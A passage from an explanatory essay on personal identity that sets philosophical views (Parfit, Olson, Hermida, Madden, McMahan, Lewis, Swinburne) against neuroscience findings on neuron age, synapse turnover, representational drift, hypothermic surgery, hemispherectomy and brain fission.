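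Parfit also had to explain how we can know whether we are the person or the animal. He thought that "I" is ambiguous, as the names of countries are. "France declared war" is about a state and "France is roughly hexagonal" is about a piece of land, and it would be silly to ask which of them France really is. Parfit used "Inner-I" for the person who directly thinks a thought and "Outer-I" for the animal that thinks it by having that person as a part. Anyone who thinks "Inner-I am the person" is right. The animal is not mistaken either, because it can be mistaken only by having a thinking part that is mistaken, and that part is right.

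The same distinction answers the objection about height and weight. "I am six feet tall" is true of Outer-I. People already use "I" to refer to more than their bodies, as when someone says "I've been splashed with mud" when only his trousers have been.

Parfit's new pronouns remove the puzzle about self-knowledge if a part of the animal does its thinking for it, but they don't help to show that this is so. An animalist who believes that the whole organism thinks, using its brain, will say that "Inner-I" refers to the organism too.

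### Olson's rejoinder

Olson agreed that the embodied part view would solve several hard problems at once. But the view needs minimalism to explain why the animal cannot think directly, so it faces the same questions about which parts are involved. It would also have strange results. If an animal cannot really think because some of its parts do not help it think, then it cannot really walk either, because some of its parts do not help it walk. There would be one thing in your chair that thinks, another that walks and a third that eats, and you would only think and direct the others.

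His other main objection is that Parfit's view is inconsistent with what Parfit says about psychological continuity. Like other followers of Locke, Parfit held that a person cannot continue to exist without it, unless it is indeterminate whether he survives. Suppose that the thinking part is the brain. A brain forms in the womb before it can support any mental life, and it can last for decades in formaldehyde after its mental life has ended. So if you are your brain, you once existed without any psychological continuity, and you may do so again.

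Parfit allowed that the thinking part need not be the brain itself, and might be related to the brain roughly as an animal is related to its body. Olson takes this to mean that your skull contains two things made of the same matter: a brain, which could be preserved in a jar after death, and a "functioning brain", which stops existing when the brain stops working.

Olson sees no more reason to believe in functioning brains than in "waking brains", which would stop existing whenever their owners fell asleep, or "sober brains", which would stop existing whenever their owners got drunk. If all these things exist, they are physically identical while their owner is awake and sober, and it is hard to see why only one of them should be thinking. The problem of too many thinkers would then return in a much worse form.

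Parfit could have avoided this problem by treating a person as a stretch of a brain's history, as the second act is a stretch of a play. The philosopher Hud Hudson holds a view like this, on which the brain's months in the womb and its years in the jar are part of the brain's history but not of yours. Parfit never adopted it. He could also have accepted that we are ordinary brains that someone might pickle, but that would have meant giving up Locke's approach, which his new view was meant to defend against animalists.

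Olson's charge does not solve the puzzle raised by the three operations. Even if Parfit is wrong about what is in the vat, animalists still have to explain who is dictating the book.

### Where would the person in the vat come from?

If animalism is true and a cerebrum is only an organ, then you stay on the bed, alive but unconscious, after your cerebrum is moved to a vat. Someone else seems to be sending messages from the vat. In 2007 the philosopher Mark Johnston called this being a "remnant person" and asked where it could have come from.

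Olson (2016), in *The remnant-person problem*, discusses the person who seems to remain when surgeons cut away everything but a living brain. If this remnant person existed before the operation, there were two people inside your skin. If not, the surgeons created a person by cutting away the body that had been keeping the brain alive. Johnston observed that removing tissue might let a new person exist if the tissue had been preventing thought, as a tumour in a foetus's brain might, but a healthy body doesn't prevent thought. Olson adds that a similar problem arises when the surgeons put the brain into a new head. The remnant person then seems to vanish, yet supplying someone with the parts she lacks is "a funny way of destroying her".

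This objection is stronger than the usual one about transplants. An animalist can say that people are wrong to think *you* would be in the vat, but somebody would be, and animalism does not explain who that would be.

Olson considers several answers and finds none satisfying. One is that your brain becomes a person only when it leaves your head, but then your skull must somehow have been stopping it from being one. Another is that there is no brain in the vat at all. Peter van Inwagen holds that particles make up a larger thing only when their activity amounts to a life. On his view there are people and oak trees, but no tables, stones or brains, and the vat contains only particles arranged like a brain. There would be nothing there to think, and so no remnant person. There would also be no brain in your chair to compete with the animal.

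Olson calls this answer drastic but not obviously worse than the others. Accepting it takes away much of animalism's appeal, which came mainly from common sense. Olson argues that the constitution view does no better, because its supporters have to explain why a brain would constitute a person in a vat but not in a head. He concedes that the brain view would solve the problem, because if you are your brain, the surgeons have only moved you.

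Hermida thinks that a cerebrum kept in the vat without a brain stem could store Parfit's memories, but nobody would be there to have them. She defends "sentience animalism", the view that each of us is essentially an organism that can feel. The brain stem uses signals from the rest of the body to regulate breathing and heartbeat. Following the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, she thinks that it also turns these signals into a basic feeling of the body's condition, which Damasio calls the proto-self, and that every other experience builds on this feeling.

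Hermida thinks that if the whole brain were moved, rather than only the cerebrum, the animal might go with it, because the whole brain can still coordinate an organism's life. Her view therefore implies that a cerebrum in a vat would be nobody, that a whole brain in a vat might be the original animal, much reduced, and that neither operation would create a new person.

Hermida also thinks that the animal left without a cerebrum might still feel pain, which would give the patient a selfish reason to care what happened to it. To support this, she imagines that a car crash destroys a woman's cerebrum and doctors grow her a new one, much as axolotls, a kind of salamander, can regrow parts of theirs. The woman has to learn to walk and talk again, and remembers nothing from before the crash. Hermida expects most people to prefer this to dying, and infers that the same sentient being would be there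 to enjoy the rest of her life.

Hermida's answer depends on whether consciousness arises in the brain stem, which is still disputed, and she acknowledges that most neuroscientists do not share her view. If the brain stem only enables the cortex to produce experience, Parfit's machine could replace the brain stem. Sentience animalism also implies that none of us was ever an early foetus. Hermida cites a study that put the earliest plausible onset of feeling at 18 to 25 weeks, though the brain stem shows electrical activity from about ten weeks.

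Madden argues almost the opposite, that the animal goes with its cerebrum. He says an organism lasts because it keeps itself going, and different organisms do this in different ways. A bacterium switches on the chemistry for digesting lactose when glucose runs short. A human being also remembers where food is, learns from other people and makes plans. In a healthy adult, the cerebrum carries a vast number of the links between earlier and later states that keep the animal going, so Madden thinks the animal follows it into the vat. *Animalism with Psychology* (Francescotti 2021) also defends the view that we are animals but would still go with our brains.

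If Madden is right, the remnant person is you, and animalists can agree with Parfit about all three operations. But the breathing body on the bed must then be a new organism. Madden compares it to a cutting taken from a plant, though this cutting is much larger than its parent. He sees nothing mysterious in making a thing by detaching it from its surroundings, since a sculptor makes a figurine by carving away the wood around it.

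Hermida finds it very implausible that a cerebrum could be a human animal, because it cannot regulate a life. The body on the bed can regulate one, and its heart and lungs never stopped working, so it is hard to believe that it came into existence during the operation. Madden's comparison also depends on how one counts links. He suggests counting a separate link for each thing a person knows, which favours the cerebrum, but he counts far fewer links for breathing and digestion.

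His answer to the problem of thinking parts does not depend on that count. He suggests that a thing has mental states if it contains systems whose *function* is to connect that thing's senses, behaviour and inner states. An engine's function is to move the whole car, not the car minus one door. Similarly, the brain's function is to guide the animal, so it is the animal that thinks. This gives animalists a reason to prefer the animal to its brain, which Olson's original argument did not. A supporter of the brain view can reply that the heart, not the animal, does the beating, even though the heart also works for the good of the whole animal.

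## What in a brain stays the same over a lifetime?

A woman of seventy has had one brain since she was seven. But a brain includes several things that change at very different speeds: its cells, the molecules in them, the synapses that join them, the patterns in which the cells respond to the world, and the electrical activity at any moment. Anyone who says the woman is her brain, part of it, or what it does needs at least one of these to last from seven to seventy.

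### Dating neurons by their DNA

Most of a person's neurons are as old as the person, while the lining of the colon renews itself within about a week and the skin within about a month. Popular Science's *Even old brains can make new neurons, study suggests* uses these facts to correct the common belief that the body replaces all its cells every seven years.

This was hard to establish in humans because the usual way to find new cells is to inject a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, and its toxicity limits its use in people. Spalding, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2005), in *Retrospective Birth Dating of Cells*, instead used carbon-14, a rare radioactive form of carbon that people already have in their bodies. Nuclear tests above ground roughly doubled the amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere in the 1950s and early 1960s. After the test ban treaty of 1963, the excess fell by half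 about every eleven years as the oceans and living things absorbed it. Plants take in carbon from the air, and people eat plants or animals fed on plants, so the level in the body follows the level in the air. A cell keeps replacing most of its molecules, but it keeps its DNA after its last division, so the carbon-14 in that DNA shows roughly when the cell formed.

Spalding and her team first tested the method on cells whose age they knew. White blood cells, which live only briefly, matched the air at the time of sampling. Brain tissue from infants who had died many years earlier matched the air shortly after their births. The team then separated neurons from the other cells in adult brains. Each measurement needed DNA from about 15 million cells, so it gave the average age of a population, accurate to about two years. In three adults with an average age of 35, the cells of the small intestine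 were about 11 years old on average. Neurons from the occipital cortex, at the back of the head, were as old as the people they came from.

*The Age of Human Cerebral Cortex Neurons* (Bhardwaj, Curtis and colleagues, 2006) extended the work to every lobe of the cortex in seven people. In the two who were born after the tests, the neurons had formed, on average, about four months before birth, and the other cortical cells about five and a half years after birth.

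An average could hide a small number of new neurons. The five people born before the tests were a more sensitive check, because their original neurons should contain only the old, low level of carbon-14. If even 1% of their neurons had formed since the tests, the extra carbon would have been detectable, but Bhardwaj and colleagues found none in people aged up to 72. They also examined the brains of cancer patients who had received a chemical that labels dividing cells, and found no labelled neurons in the cortex. They could not rule out new neurons that die within about four months, or new neurons in a diseased or injured brain.

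In 2005, Spalding and colleagues found that the neurons of the cerebellum, like those of the cortex, form by early childhood. The cortex and cerebellum together hold nearly all the brain's neurons, so Crick's "pack of neurons" is nearly the same at age seventy as at seven, apart from the neurons that have died. Many of the brain's other cells die and are replaced, so if a person were the whole collection of brain cells, the cells in that collection would change throughout life.

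### New neurons in the hippocampus

The best-known exception is the hippocampus, part of which Molaison lost in his operation. In *Dynamics of hippocampal neurogenesis in adult humans*, Spalding, Bergmann and colleagues (2013) dated hippocampal neurons from people who had died between the ages of 19 and 92. Even the oldest person's neurons had more carbon-14 in their DNA than the air held before 1955, so some of them must have formed after that year, when that person was already 42.

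The measurements best fit a model in which about a third of hippocampal neurons belong to a renewing group and the rest last for life. About 1.75% of the neurons in the renewing group are replaced each year, or some 700 a day. Given the data, the group could make up anywhere from 12% to 63% of hippocampal neurons.

Sorrells, Paredes and colleagues (2018) looked for young neurons directly. In *Human hippocampal neurogenesis drops sharply in children to undetectable levels in adults*, they stained hippocampal tissue for proteins typical of these cells. They counted about 1,600 per square millimetre at birth, 290 at one year old, and two or three at thirteen. They found none in 29 adults. They also noted that the carbon-14 results varied widely between people, and that many individual samples were consistent with little or no renewal.

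Differences in how well the tissue was preserved may explain part of the disagreement. Loumpourdi (2026), in *Do new neurons grow in the adult human hippocampus?*, notes that delays after death and long storage in fixative can weaken the staining. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Sorrells and his team also examined tissue that was removed during epilepsy operations and placed in fixative within an hour.

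More recent studies identify cells by which genes are active in them. *Identification of proliferating neural progenitors in the adult human hippocampus* (2025) reports dividing cells of the kind that produce neurons. But only five of the 14 adults had them, according to Popular Science, and Sorrells suggested that they might be another type of cell or a result of disease. *Human hippocampal neurogenesis in adulthood, ageing and Alzheimer's disease* (*Nature*, February 2026) analyses 355,997 cell nuclei from adults ranging from the young to "SuperAgers", old people with exceptional memories. It identifies neural stem cells, immature neurons and cells at a stage between the two. Scientific American's *‘Super agers’ with great memory have more young brain cells* reports that an estimated 0.01% of neurons in the hippocampus were new, and that each group in the study contained ten people or fewer.

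A commentary from May 2026, *Harnessing the stem cell potential in the human hippocampus*, finds the evidence for new neurons more coherent than the debate suggests. It adds that researchers have grown neurons in a dish from hippocampal tissue surgically removed from patients with epilepsy. Adults probably make some new hippocampal neurons, but nobody can yet say with confidence how many, or whether everyone does.

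Whether the adult hippocampus grows new neurons could matter a great deal for memory and Alzheimer's disease, but it matters much less for whether a woman of seventy has the same neurons she had as a girl. At 700 a day for fifty years, her hippocampus would have added about 13 million neurons, or roughly one for every 6,700 in her brain.

### Molecules and wiring

A neuron can last seventy years, but most of its matter does not. It resembles the ship of Theseus, the ship in an ancient puzzle that had its planks replaced one at a time until none of the originals remained. Someone who thinks that a person is a pack of neurons must therefore accept that a thing can survive the gradual replacement of nearly all its matter. Most people would accept this of a living cell, but it means that neurons cannot be special because their matter lasts.

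The DNA in the woman's cortical neurons is an exception, because she has had most of it since before she was born. But it is a poor candidate for what makes her who she is, because the same genetic sequence is in the skin cells she sheds every month, and it contains no record of anything that has happened to her.

Many neuroscientists think that the brain records experience in its synapses. In *Connectome* (2012), the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung argued that a person is more than their genes, writing, "You are your connectome." A connectome is the complete map of the connections between a brain's neurons. Seung's proposal is attractive because these connections differ between people and change as people learn. He also described a theory that the brain holds a memory briefly through continued firing and stores it for the long term in its connections.

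If a person is a particular set of connections, it matters how long connections last. Nobody has followed synapses through a human life, but researchers can watch them in mice. Most synapses that excite a neuron sit on dendritic spines, tiny bumps on its branches visible under a powerful microscope. For *Impermanence of dendritic spines in live adult CA1 hippocampus* (2015), Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer implanted glass tubes above the hippocampus in live mice and photographed the same spines through them every three days.

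Nearly half the spines appeared to last throughout the first experiment, which ran for three weeks, but this makes them look more permanent than they are. Hippocampal spines grow so close together that two can look like one, and such a pair disappears from view only when both spines have gone. When the team examined slices of tissue with a much sharper microscope, 23% of the apparently single spines turned out to be two, and another 6% were three.

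After the team corrected for this, the best-fitting model had no permanent spines and an average spine lifetime of about ten days. On that model, only about 5% of spines would remain after thirty days. Attardo's team concluded that this part of the hippocampus almost completely replaces its pattern of connections within three to six weeks, though they could not rule out a small group of permanent spines. *Multiphoton imaging of hippocampal neural circuits* describes later work with sharper imaging in live mice, in which about 40% of spines turned over within four days.

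The cortex is much more stable. When Attardo and colleagues reanalysed earlier data from the mouse neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, about 60% of the spines seemed to be permanent, while the rest lasted about five days. They suggested that spines might last as long as each area needs to keep information, since a mouse's hippocampus seems to hold a memory for only three or four weeks. That would help Seung's case, because a person's oldest memories could depend on the longest-lasting connections. But the cortical recordings covered only 28 days, so the spines that seemed permanent may not last for decades.

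If Seung's slogan refers to one exact set of connections, hardly anyone would survive a month, assuming that human spines behave at all like those of mice. But he could mean something less strict, since a connectome might remain the same network as its connections change, just as a city's road network can when some streets close and others open. In that case, the connections alone do not explain why the connectome is still *hers* after so many of them have changed. Part of the explanation is presumably that they still join the same neurons. Whether a network could also survive the deliberate replacement of its neurons depends on the criterion of survival one accepts.

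Reviewers of Seung's book raised a different problem. Koch observed that biologists had known the wiring of a tiny nematode worm for 25 years without being able to read its mind. Daniel Levitin added that one would also need to know the chemicals in the brain and the rules by which experience changes the connections. Both points give reason to doubt that wiring alone can explain a mind, though wiring might still be what stays the same over a lifetime.

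### Representational drift

Neurons can also change what they respond to. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes an experiment by Laura Driscoll and others in which mice ran through a T-shaped maze they had already mastered. Over days and weeks, neurons in the parietal cortex gradually came to respond most to different places in the maze. A computer program trained on one day to work out a mouse's position from the activity of its neurons was therefore less accurate on days further from that one. Neuroscientists call this gradual change representational drift when the animal's behaviour stays the same.

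Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, measured how far it goes. They recorded more than 110,000 neurons in six mice that walked round a figure-eight maze in up to 14 sessions over 47 days. For each place in the maze, they compared the pattern of activity across the neurons in one session with the pattern in another. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical pattern, and 0 would mean no resemblance. Between neighbouring sessions the average was 0.47, but between the sessions furthest apart it was only 0.12. The decline closely followed an exponential curve:

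similarity = 0.505 × e^(−*n*/9.5), where *n* is the number of sessions between the two recordings.

In sessions about three and a half days apart, the similarity in the mice's brain activity for each place halved roughly every 23 days. It showed no sign of levelling off, so no part of that activity seemed to be lasting.

A mouse's brain activity may change simply because the mouse walks differently. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* attributes part of the drift in several brain areas to such changes in behaviour. Peters and his team measured each mouse's speed, acceleration and the force it applied, but when they statistically removed the influence of these factors, the drift was only slightly slower.

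They also found that drift was coordinated. Areas of cortex concerned with vision, touch, movement and navigation all drifted at about the same rate. When the pattern in one area changed unusually fast or slowly between two sessions, the patterns in the others tended to do the same. The overall change was consistent with an orthogonal transformation, such as a rotation, which changes every pattern but preserves the relationships between them. If two places in the maze had similar patterns at the start, they still had similar patterns weeks later, though both patterns had changed.

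GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, found evidence that drift in the hippocampus is more than biological wear and tear. While mice explored familiar virtual surroundings, the team inhibited cells in the dentate gyrus, a region that influences the area where Attardo had watched spines. Drift in that area fell markedly, so it depends partly on signals from elsewhere. It was also concentrated around the transitions between episodes, which suggests that drift may help the brain distinguish repeated experiences.

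Some responses drift more than others. *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* reports that neurons in the mouse visual cortex responded consistently to moving stripes for weeks, while many of the same neurons responded less consistently to a film of natural scenes. But *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* reports that even the responses to stripes drifted over a month. Most of the evidence comes from mice, although *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* also cites evidence from the motor cortex of macaques.

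Other experiments suggest that storage is more stable. The Transmitter's *What makes memories last* describes how researchers took cells that had been active during learning and made them sensitive to light. Shining a light on those cells days or weeks later triggered the memory. The method switches on whole cells, so it cannot show which synapses matter, and the memory may be stored elsewhere, with these cells only triggering its recall. The magazine asked eight scientists what makes memories last. All accepted that drift is real, but they disagreed about its function. Most thought that memories depend on synapses, cells and circuits together.

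If the mouse results apply to people, no particular pattern of firing is likely to last from age seven to age seventy, even for something as familiar as the way home. The relationships between patterns are a better candidate for what stays the same. But those that Peters and his team found mirrored the shape of the maze and were much the same in all six mice, so they could not distinguish one mouse from another. The relationships among a person's memories would be far more individual, but if two people shared even those, they would be exactly alike and still be two different people.

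### When the cortex goes quiet

Some heart surgery is a harder case than sleep for anyone who identifies a person with neural activity. To repair the aorta, the main artery from the heart, surgeons sometimes have to stop the patient's circulation completely. They first cool the patient, often to 20°C or lower, so that the brain needs much less oxygen.

*Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest* (McDevitt, Gul and colleagues, 2022) reviews 40 studies in which doctors recorded the electrical activity of patients' brains from the scalp. As the brain cools, the signal weakens and breaks up into bursts. The gaps between bursts grow longer until the recording is flat, and the same stages occur in reverse as the patient warms up.

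The temperature at which this happens varies. *Brief review on systematic hypothermia for the protection of central nervous system* gives an average of 17.5°C, measured behind the nose. According to *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection*, at least three-quarters of patients still have some brain activity at 20°C, and in one study patients had to be cooled to 12.7°C before activity stopped in more than 95% of them.

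In the studies that McDevitt and his team reviewed, between 0% and 21% of patients had neurological problems afterwards, ranging from confusion to paralysis. Most patients therefore recovered without any problems that their doctors noticed. Few of the studies examined mental abilities in detail, but surgeons have operated this way for decades and would probably have noticed if patients woke up with no memory of their lives.

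Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, studied 36 patients whose circulation was stopped during surgery. They interviewed 35 of them, typically six days after surgery, once each had passed a short test of their mental state. Only nine patients had usable brain recordings. While the circulation was stopped, three of the nine showed slow waves like those of sleep, and the other six had flat recordings. Because all but one of the 36 patients were interviewed, at least five of those six recovered well enough to talk to the researchers.

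Ross and his team think that some patients may have been conscious during the operation. They had played the words "apple, pear, banana" through headphones, and although nobody remembered hearing them, three patients named those fruits when asked for the first three fruits that came to mind. This is weak evidence, because many people would name those fruits anyway and the study did not compare the patients with people who had not heard the recording.

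Electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined signals of many cells in the cortex and can miss scattered or deep activity, so a flat recording does not show that every neuron has stopped firing. But the large-scale activity that neuroscientists associate with thought and perception seems to stop in some patients who later wake up as themselves. Long-term memories must therefore be able to survive without that activity, which supports the theory that the brain stores them in its structure.

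This is a problem for the reading of Crick on which a person is the *behaviour* of neurons. Someone who accepts that reading could say that the patient stops existing on the operating table and exists again on rewarming, but they would have to explain what makes the new activity a continuation of this patient's life and not the start of someone else's. The obvious answer is that it occurs in the same neurons, with much the same connections. If so, the neurons and their connections preserve the patient through the operation, and the activity is something they do before and after it.

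A defender of the behaviour reading could instead count everything a living cell does as behaviour, including the slow chemistry that continues in the cold. That would avoid the gap, but liver cells also carry out chemistry of this kind, and Crick did not mean to identify joys and memories with it. Churchland's suggestion that the self is a set of capacities fits the surgery better, because a cooled patient can keep the ability to remember a wedding without using it. But this ability seems to last only because the structure that supports it lasts.

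### The five candidates compared

| Candidate | How long it lasts | Could it carry identity through an ordinary life? |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Nearly all neurons last a lifetime unless they die early; many other brain cells do not | Yes, if the cells in question are neurons |
| Molecules | The cell keeps replacing most of them, but not its DNA | No |
| Synapses | In mice, about ten days in part of the hippocampus; over half in the neocortex seem permanent | Only if a network can stay the same while its connections change |
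| Patterns of response | In mice, similarity can halve in about three weeks, though relationships between patterns last longer | Not as particular patterns; perhaps as relationships between them |
| Ongoing activity | Continues through sleep but can stop, as far as doctors can measure, in deep cooling | Perhaps, but people can survive without it for a time |

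## Can brain continuity settle who survives?

Most of a person's neurons last a lifetime, so tying survival to the brain gives the expected answer in ordinary life. This rule is harder to apply when surgeons remove half of a brain, or when philosophers imagine dividing a brain, rebuilding it bit by bit or copying it. In these cases, people who agree that survival depends on the brain can still disagree about who survives.

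### Three brain-based criteria

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested that I am whatever sustains my mental life. He compared the word "I" with the word "gold". People talked about gold for thousands of years before chemists discovered what it was, and someone can likewise talk about herself without knowing what keeps her memories and experiences going. Nagel thought the brain almost certainly does this. He took himself to be more than his brain, because his arms and legs were also parts of him, but he thought his functioning brain was the one part he could not survive losing.

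Parfit, who later argued that we are the thinking parts of animals, had earlier defended what he called the narrow, brain-based psychological criterion. It has three clauses:

1. A future person is me if he is uniquely psychologically continuous with me and this continuity has its normal cause, which is enough of the same brain.
2. A future person is not me if he is neither uniquely psychologically continuous with me nor has enough of the same brain.
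3. In all other cases, the question of whether he is me has no answer, and there is nothing further to find out.

Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character. "Uniquely" means that nobody else is continuous with me in the same way at that time.

In *The Metaphysics of Brain Death*, McMahan claims that each of us is essentially a mind, and that a mind lasts as long as enough of the cerebral hemispheres survives to be capable in principle of producing consciousness. This view requires physical continuity, because the same tissue has to survive, but only minimal functional continuity, because the tissue has to keep its capacity for consciousness but not any particular memory or trait.

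The words "in principle" matter in cases of irreversible coma. McMahan compares the reticular formation, a network mainly in the brain stem, to an on-off switch. If an injury destroys it, the patient falls into a coma that no doctor can reverse. But her hemispheres may be intact, and if someone invented a replacement for the switch, the same mind would wake up. He concludes that she still exists during the coma. If her hemispheres died instead, and surgeons replaced them with perfect duplicates, the result would be a new mind.

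On a purely psychological criterion, a person survives if exactly one later person is psychologically continuous with her, whatever causes the continuity. On this view, her brain matters only because nothing else can yet sustain such continuity.

Suppose a disease wiped out all of a man's memories, beliefs, plans and character but left his cortex able to support new experiences. He would not survive on the purely psychological criterion, but he would on McMahan's. On Parfit's, the question of whether he survived would have no answer, because the patient would have the man's brain without being psychologically continuous with him.

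Bernard Williams gave a reason to side with McMahan here. In a 1970 paper, he imagined being told that he would be tortured the next day and that he would lose all his memories first. He thought he would still fear the pain, and that losing his memories would be one more thing to dread. Followers of Locke can reply that this fear is a habit, formed in a world where whoever wakes up in your body tomorrow nearly always remembers today.

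### How much brain is enough?

Neither Parfit nor McMahan says how much is "enough", but some operations for severe epilepsy help narrow it down. When seizures start in one hemisphere and drugs cannot control them, surgeons sometimes remove that hemisphere (a hemispherectomy). In a hemispherotomy, they leave much of it in the skull but cut its connections to the rest of the nervous system.

*Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes six people aged 20 to 31 who had lost a hemisphere between the ages of three months and eleven years. On tests with a population average of 100, they scored between 91 and 118 for verbal comprehension and between 72 and 95 for perceptual organisation (tasks such as visual puzzles). Language usually depends mainly on the left hemisphere, but the two participants who had lost that hemisphere scored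 101 and 109 for verbal comprehension.

The team also scanned the participants at rest to see which areas of cortex became more and less active together. In healthy people these areas form a standard set of networks, most of which extend across both hemispheres. The researchers looked for seven of these networks and found all of them in the single hemispheres. Connections within each network were about as strong as in a comparison group of 1,482 healthy people. Connections between networks were stronger than usual in almost every participant, which may partly explain how one hemisphere takes over the work of two.

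Kliemann and colleagues chose people who were doing well. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) studied a more typical group of 26 people after a hemispherotomy. The 22 with a recorded IQ scored from 47 to 102, with a median of 77. Many had been ill from infancy, so the operation may not be the main reason for the low scores.

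An adult who loses a hemisphere is a better test for personal identity than a baby or child, because a baby of three months has few memories or plans to lose, and a child's brain can reorganise itself. *Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a man whose stroke at 39 destroyed nearly all of his right hemisphere. He could no longer see things to his left, and the left side of his body was weak and stiff. But he kept his language and knew who and where he was. After three years he went back to work part-time as a graphic designer. At 45 he scored 26 out of 30 on a standard test of mental abilities, and most of the four points he lost were on visual and spatial tasks.

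Presumably nobody who knew this man thought someone else had come back to work. One hemisphere, with the rest of the brain, can therefore be enough for a person to survive. But he lost the right hemisphere, and an adult who loses the left usually loses much of their language too. How much less than half the brain would be enough depends on the criterion. Feeling anything at all may require only a small part of the tissue that a person needs to remember her life and carry on with her plans, so the minimum is probably lower on McMahan's criterion than on Parfit's.

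### When both halves survive

If either half of a cerebrum is enough, a person could apparently survive twice. The philosopher David Wiggins described such a case in 1967, and Parfit made it famous. In Parfit's version, he is one of three identical brothers. His body is dying, and so are both of his brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into each brother's body. Two men wake up, whom philosophers often call Lefty and Righty. Both seem to remember Parfit's life, and both have his character. The argument from this case, known as fission, runs as follows:

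1. If the surgeons had transplanted only the left half and destroyed the right, Lefty would have been Parfit.
2. If they had transplanted only the right half and destroyed the left, Righty would have been Parfit.
3. When both transplants succeed, each man is related to Parfit exactly as he would have been if he were the only one.
4. Parfit cannot be both men. If Lefty and Righty were each identical with Parfit, they would be identical with each other, but they are two people who may live in different countries and die in different years.
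5. Nothing about either man makes him a better candidate than the other, so Parfit is not just one of them.
6. Therefore Parfit is neither of them, and he has ceased to exist because both operations worked.

Whether Lefty is Parfit therefore depends on what happened to Righty, perhaps in another room. This follows from the word "uniquely" in Parfit's criterion, and McMahan later also required that a brain's continuity not branch.

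Some philosophers accept that identity can depend on whether a rival candidate exists. Robert Nozick used the example of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who scattered when the Nazis came to power. He imagined that a few members kept meeting in Istanbul and were right to consider themselves the Vienna Circle, provided nobody else was carrying it on. If a larger group had been meeting in America all along, that group would have been the Vienna Circle instead. This seems acceptable for a club, but it is harder to accept that a man in a hospital bed could exist only because an operation down the corridor failed.

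Parfit used the argument to reach a different conclusion. Before the operation, he has no reason to dread it as he would dread death, because each of the two men will have everything he would have had as the sole survivor, and an operation that succeeds twice can hardly be as bad as one that fails. If Parfit will be neither man, but his prospects are still about as good as ordinary survival, then identity is not what matters in survival. He thought that psychological continuity matters instead, whether or not it branches.

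Nobody has carried out such an operation. The closest real case may be the hemispherotomy, which can leave two living hemispheres in one skull with no connection between them. In split-brain patients, by contrast, both hemispheres are still connected to the body. Bauer and colleagues studied the default-mode network, a group of regions that becomes more active when people daydream or remember. Two of their patients had brain scans before and after surgery. Each had a single network before surgery and two separate ones a month after, one in each hemisphere.

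In the eight patients whose isolated hemisphere was intact enough to study, parts of this network were still working together. The researchers think consciousness requires the network, but that finding it does not prove consciousness. They also found that the network's usual opposition to other areas was weaker in the isolated hemispheres, so any consciousness in them might be dim. An isolated hemisphere cannot speak, move or answer questions. If one is conscious, something like fission has already happened to a few epilepsy patients, though the halves were unequal and one was badly diseased.

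#### Lewis, Swinburne and the case for identity

David Lewis denied that fission ends anyone's existence. He thought a person is made up of stages, as a road is made up of stretches. Two roads can share a stretch before they fork, and there they look like one road. Lewis thought Lefty and Righty had both existed all along and had shared their stages up to the operation. On his view, both survive it, so identity and what matters in survival always occur together.

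On this view, the number of people sitting in a chair today can depend on what surgeons do next year. Parfit also objected that if Lefty died soon after the operation, he would not get the long life he had wanted beforehand, even though his relation to Righty would contain everything that matters. Lewis replied that two people who shared one brain could not have had separate wishes. They could wish only that at least one of them would live on, and Righty's survival would fulfil that wish.

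The British philosopher Richard Swinburne denied that Parfit must be neither man just because nothing favours either. He imagined a mad surgeon who is about to divide your brain and lets you choose which of the resulting people he will torture and which he will give a fortune. You would probably see the choice as a gamble, and it could be a gamble only if you might turn out to be one of the two and not the other. Swinburne, who thought that you go where your soul goes, concluded that there is a further fact about which person you would be, one that no amount of information about your brain or memories would reveal.

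This preserves the ordinary belief that survival is all or nothing. But nobody could check the result, since Lefty and Righty would each sincerely say that they had won or lost the gamble. If souls can move without leaving a trace in memory or behaviour, you also can't know that you have the same soul today as yesterday. The feeling that the choice is a gamble shows only that people believe there is a fact about who survives.

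Other philosophers agree that fission would be nearly as good as survival but still think that identity matters. Mark Johnston argued that people ordinarily care about their own futures, and that one bizarre exception does not prove they have been caring about the wrong thing. He thought that if fission happened, it would be reasonable to extend to Lefty and Righty the concern one normally has for oneself, without changing that concern in other cases. Peter Unger thought that fission also has a drawback, which he called a loss of focus. Parfit's single life would become two competing ones, with Lefty and Righty both feeling entitled to the same marriage and unfinished book.

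Johnston's reply works well as long as fission remains a bizarre exception. It is less useful for brain repair or copying, where someone would have to decide in advance whether an unusual kind of continuity was worth having.

### Replacing a brain a little at a time

Imagine that surgeons replace 5% of a woman's cerebrum every year, choosing the tissue at random, so that they sometimes remove tissue they put in earlier. The fraction of the original that remains is

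original fraction = 0.95ⁿ, where *n* is the number of years.

This gives about 60% after ten years, 36% after twenty and 8% after fifty. But each year's cerebrum shares 95% of its tissue with the previous year's.

Suppose that "enough of the same brain" means at least half of the cerebrum, as the hemispherectomy patients might suggest. If one compares the woman's first cerebrum directly with her latest, the overlap drops below half in the fourteenth year, so the patient after twenty years is somebody else. If one instead requires only a chain, in which each year's cerebrum overlaps enough with the next, she is still the same woman after twenty years, and even after a hundred, when only 0.6% of the original is left.

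Direct overlap cannot be the right test of identity. The woman at the start shares 60% of her cerebrum with the woman at ten years, who shares 60% of hers with the woman at twenty years. By direct overlap, the first is identical with the second and the second with the third, but the first is not identical with the third. Yet identity is transitive, as the fourth step of the fission argument assumed. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid made the same objection to Locke. An old general may remember being a young officer, who remembered being a boy, although the general has forgotten being the boy.

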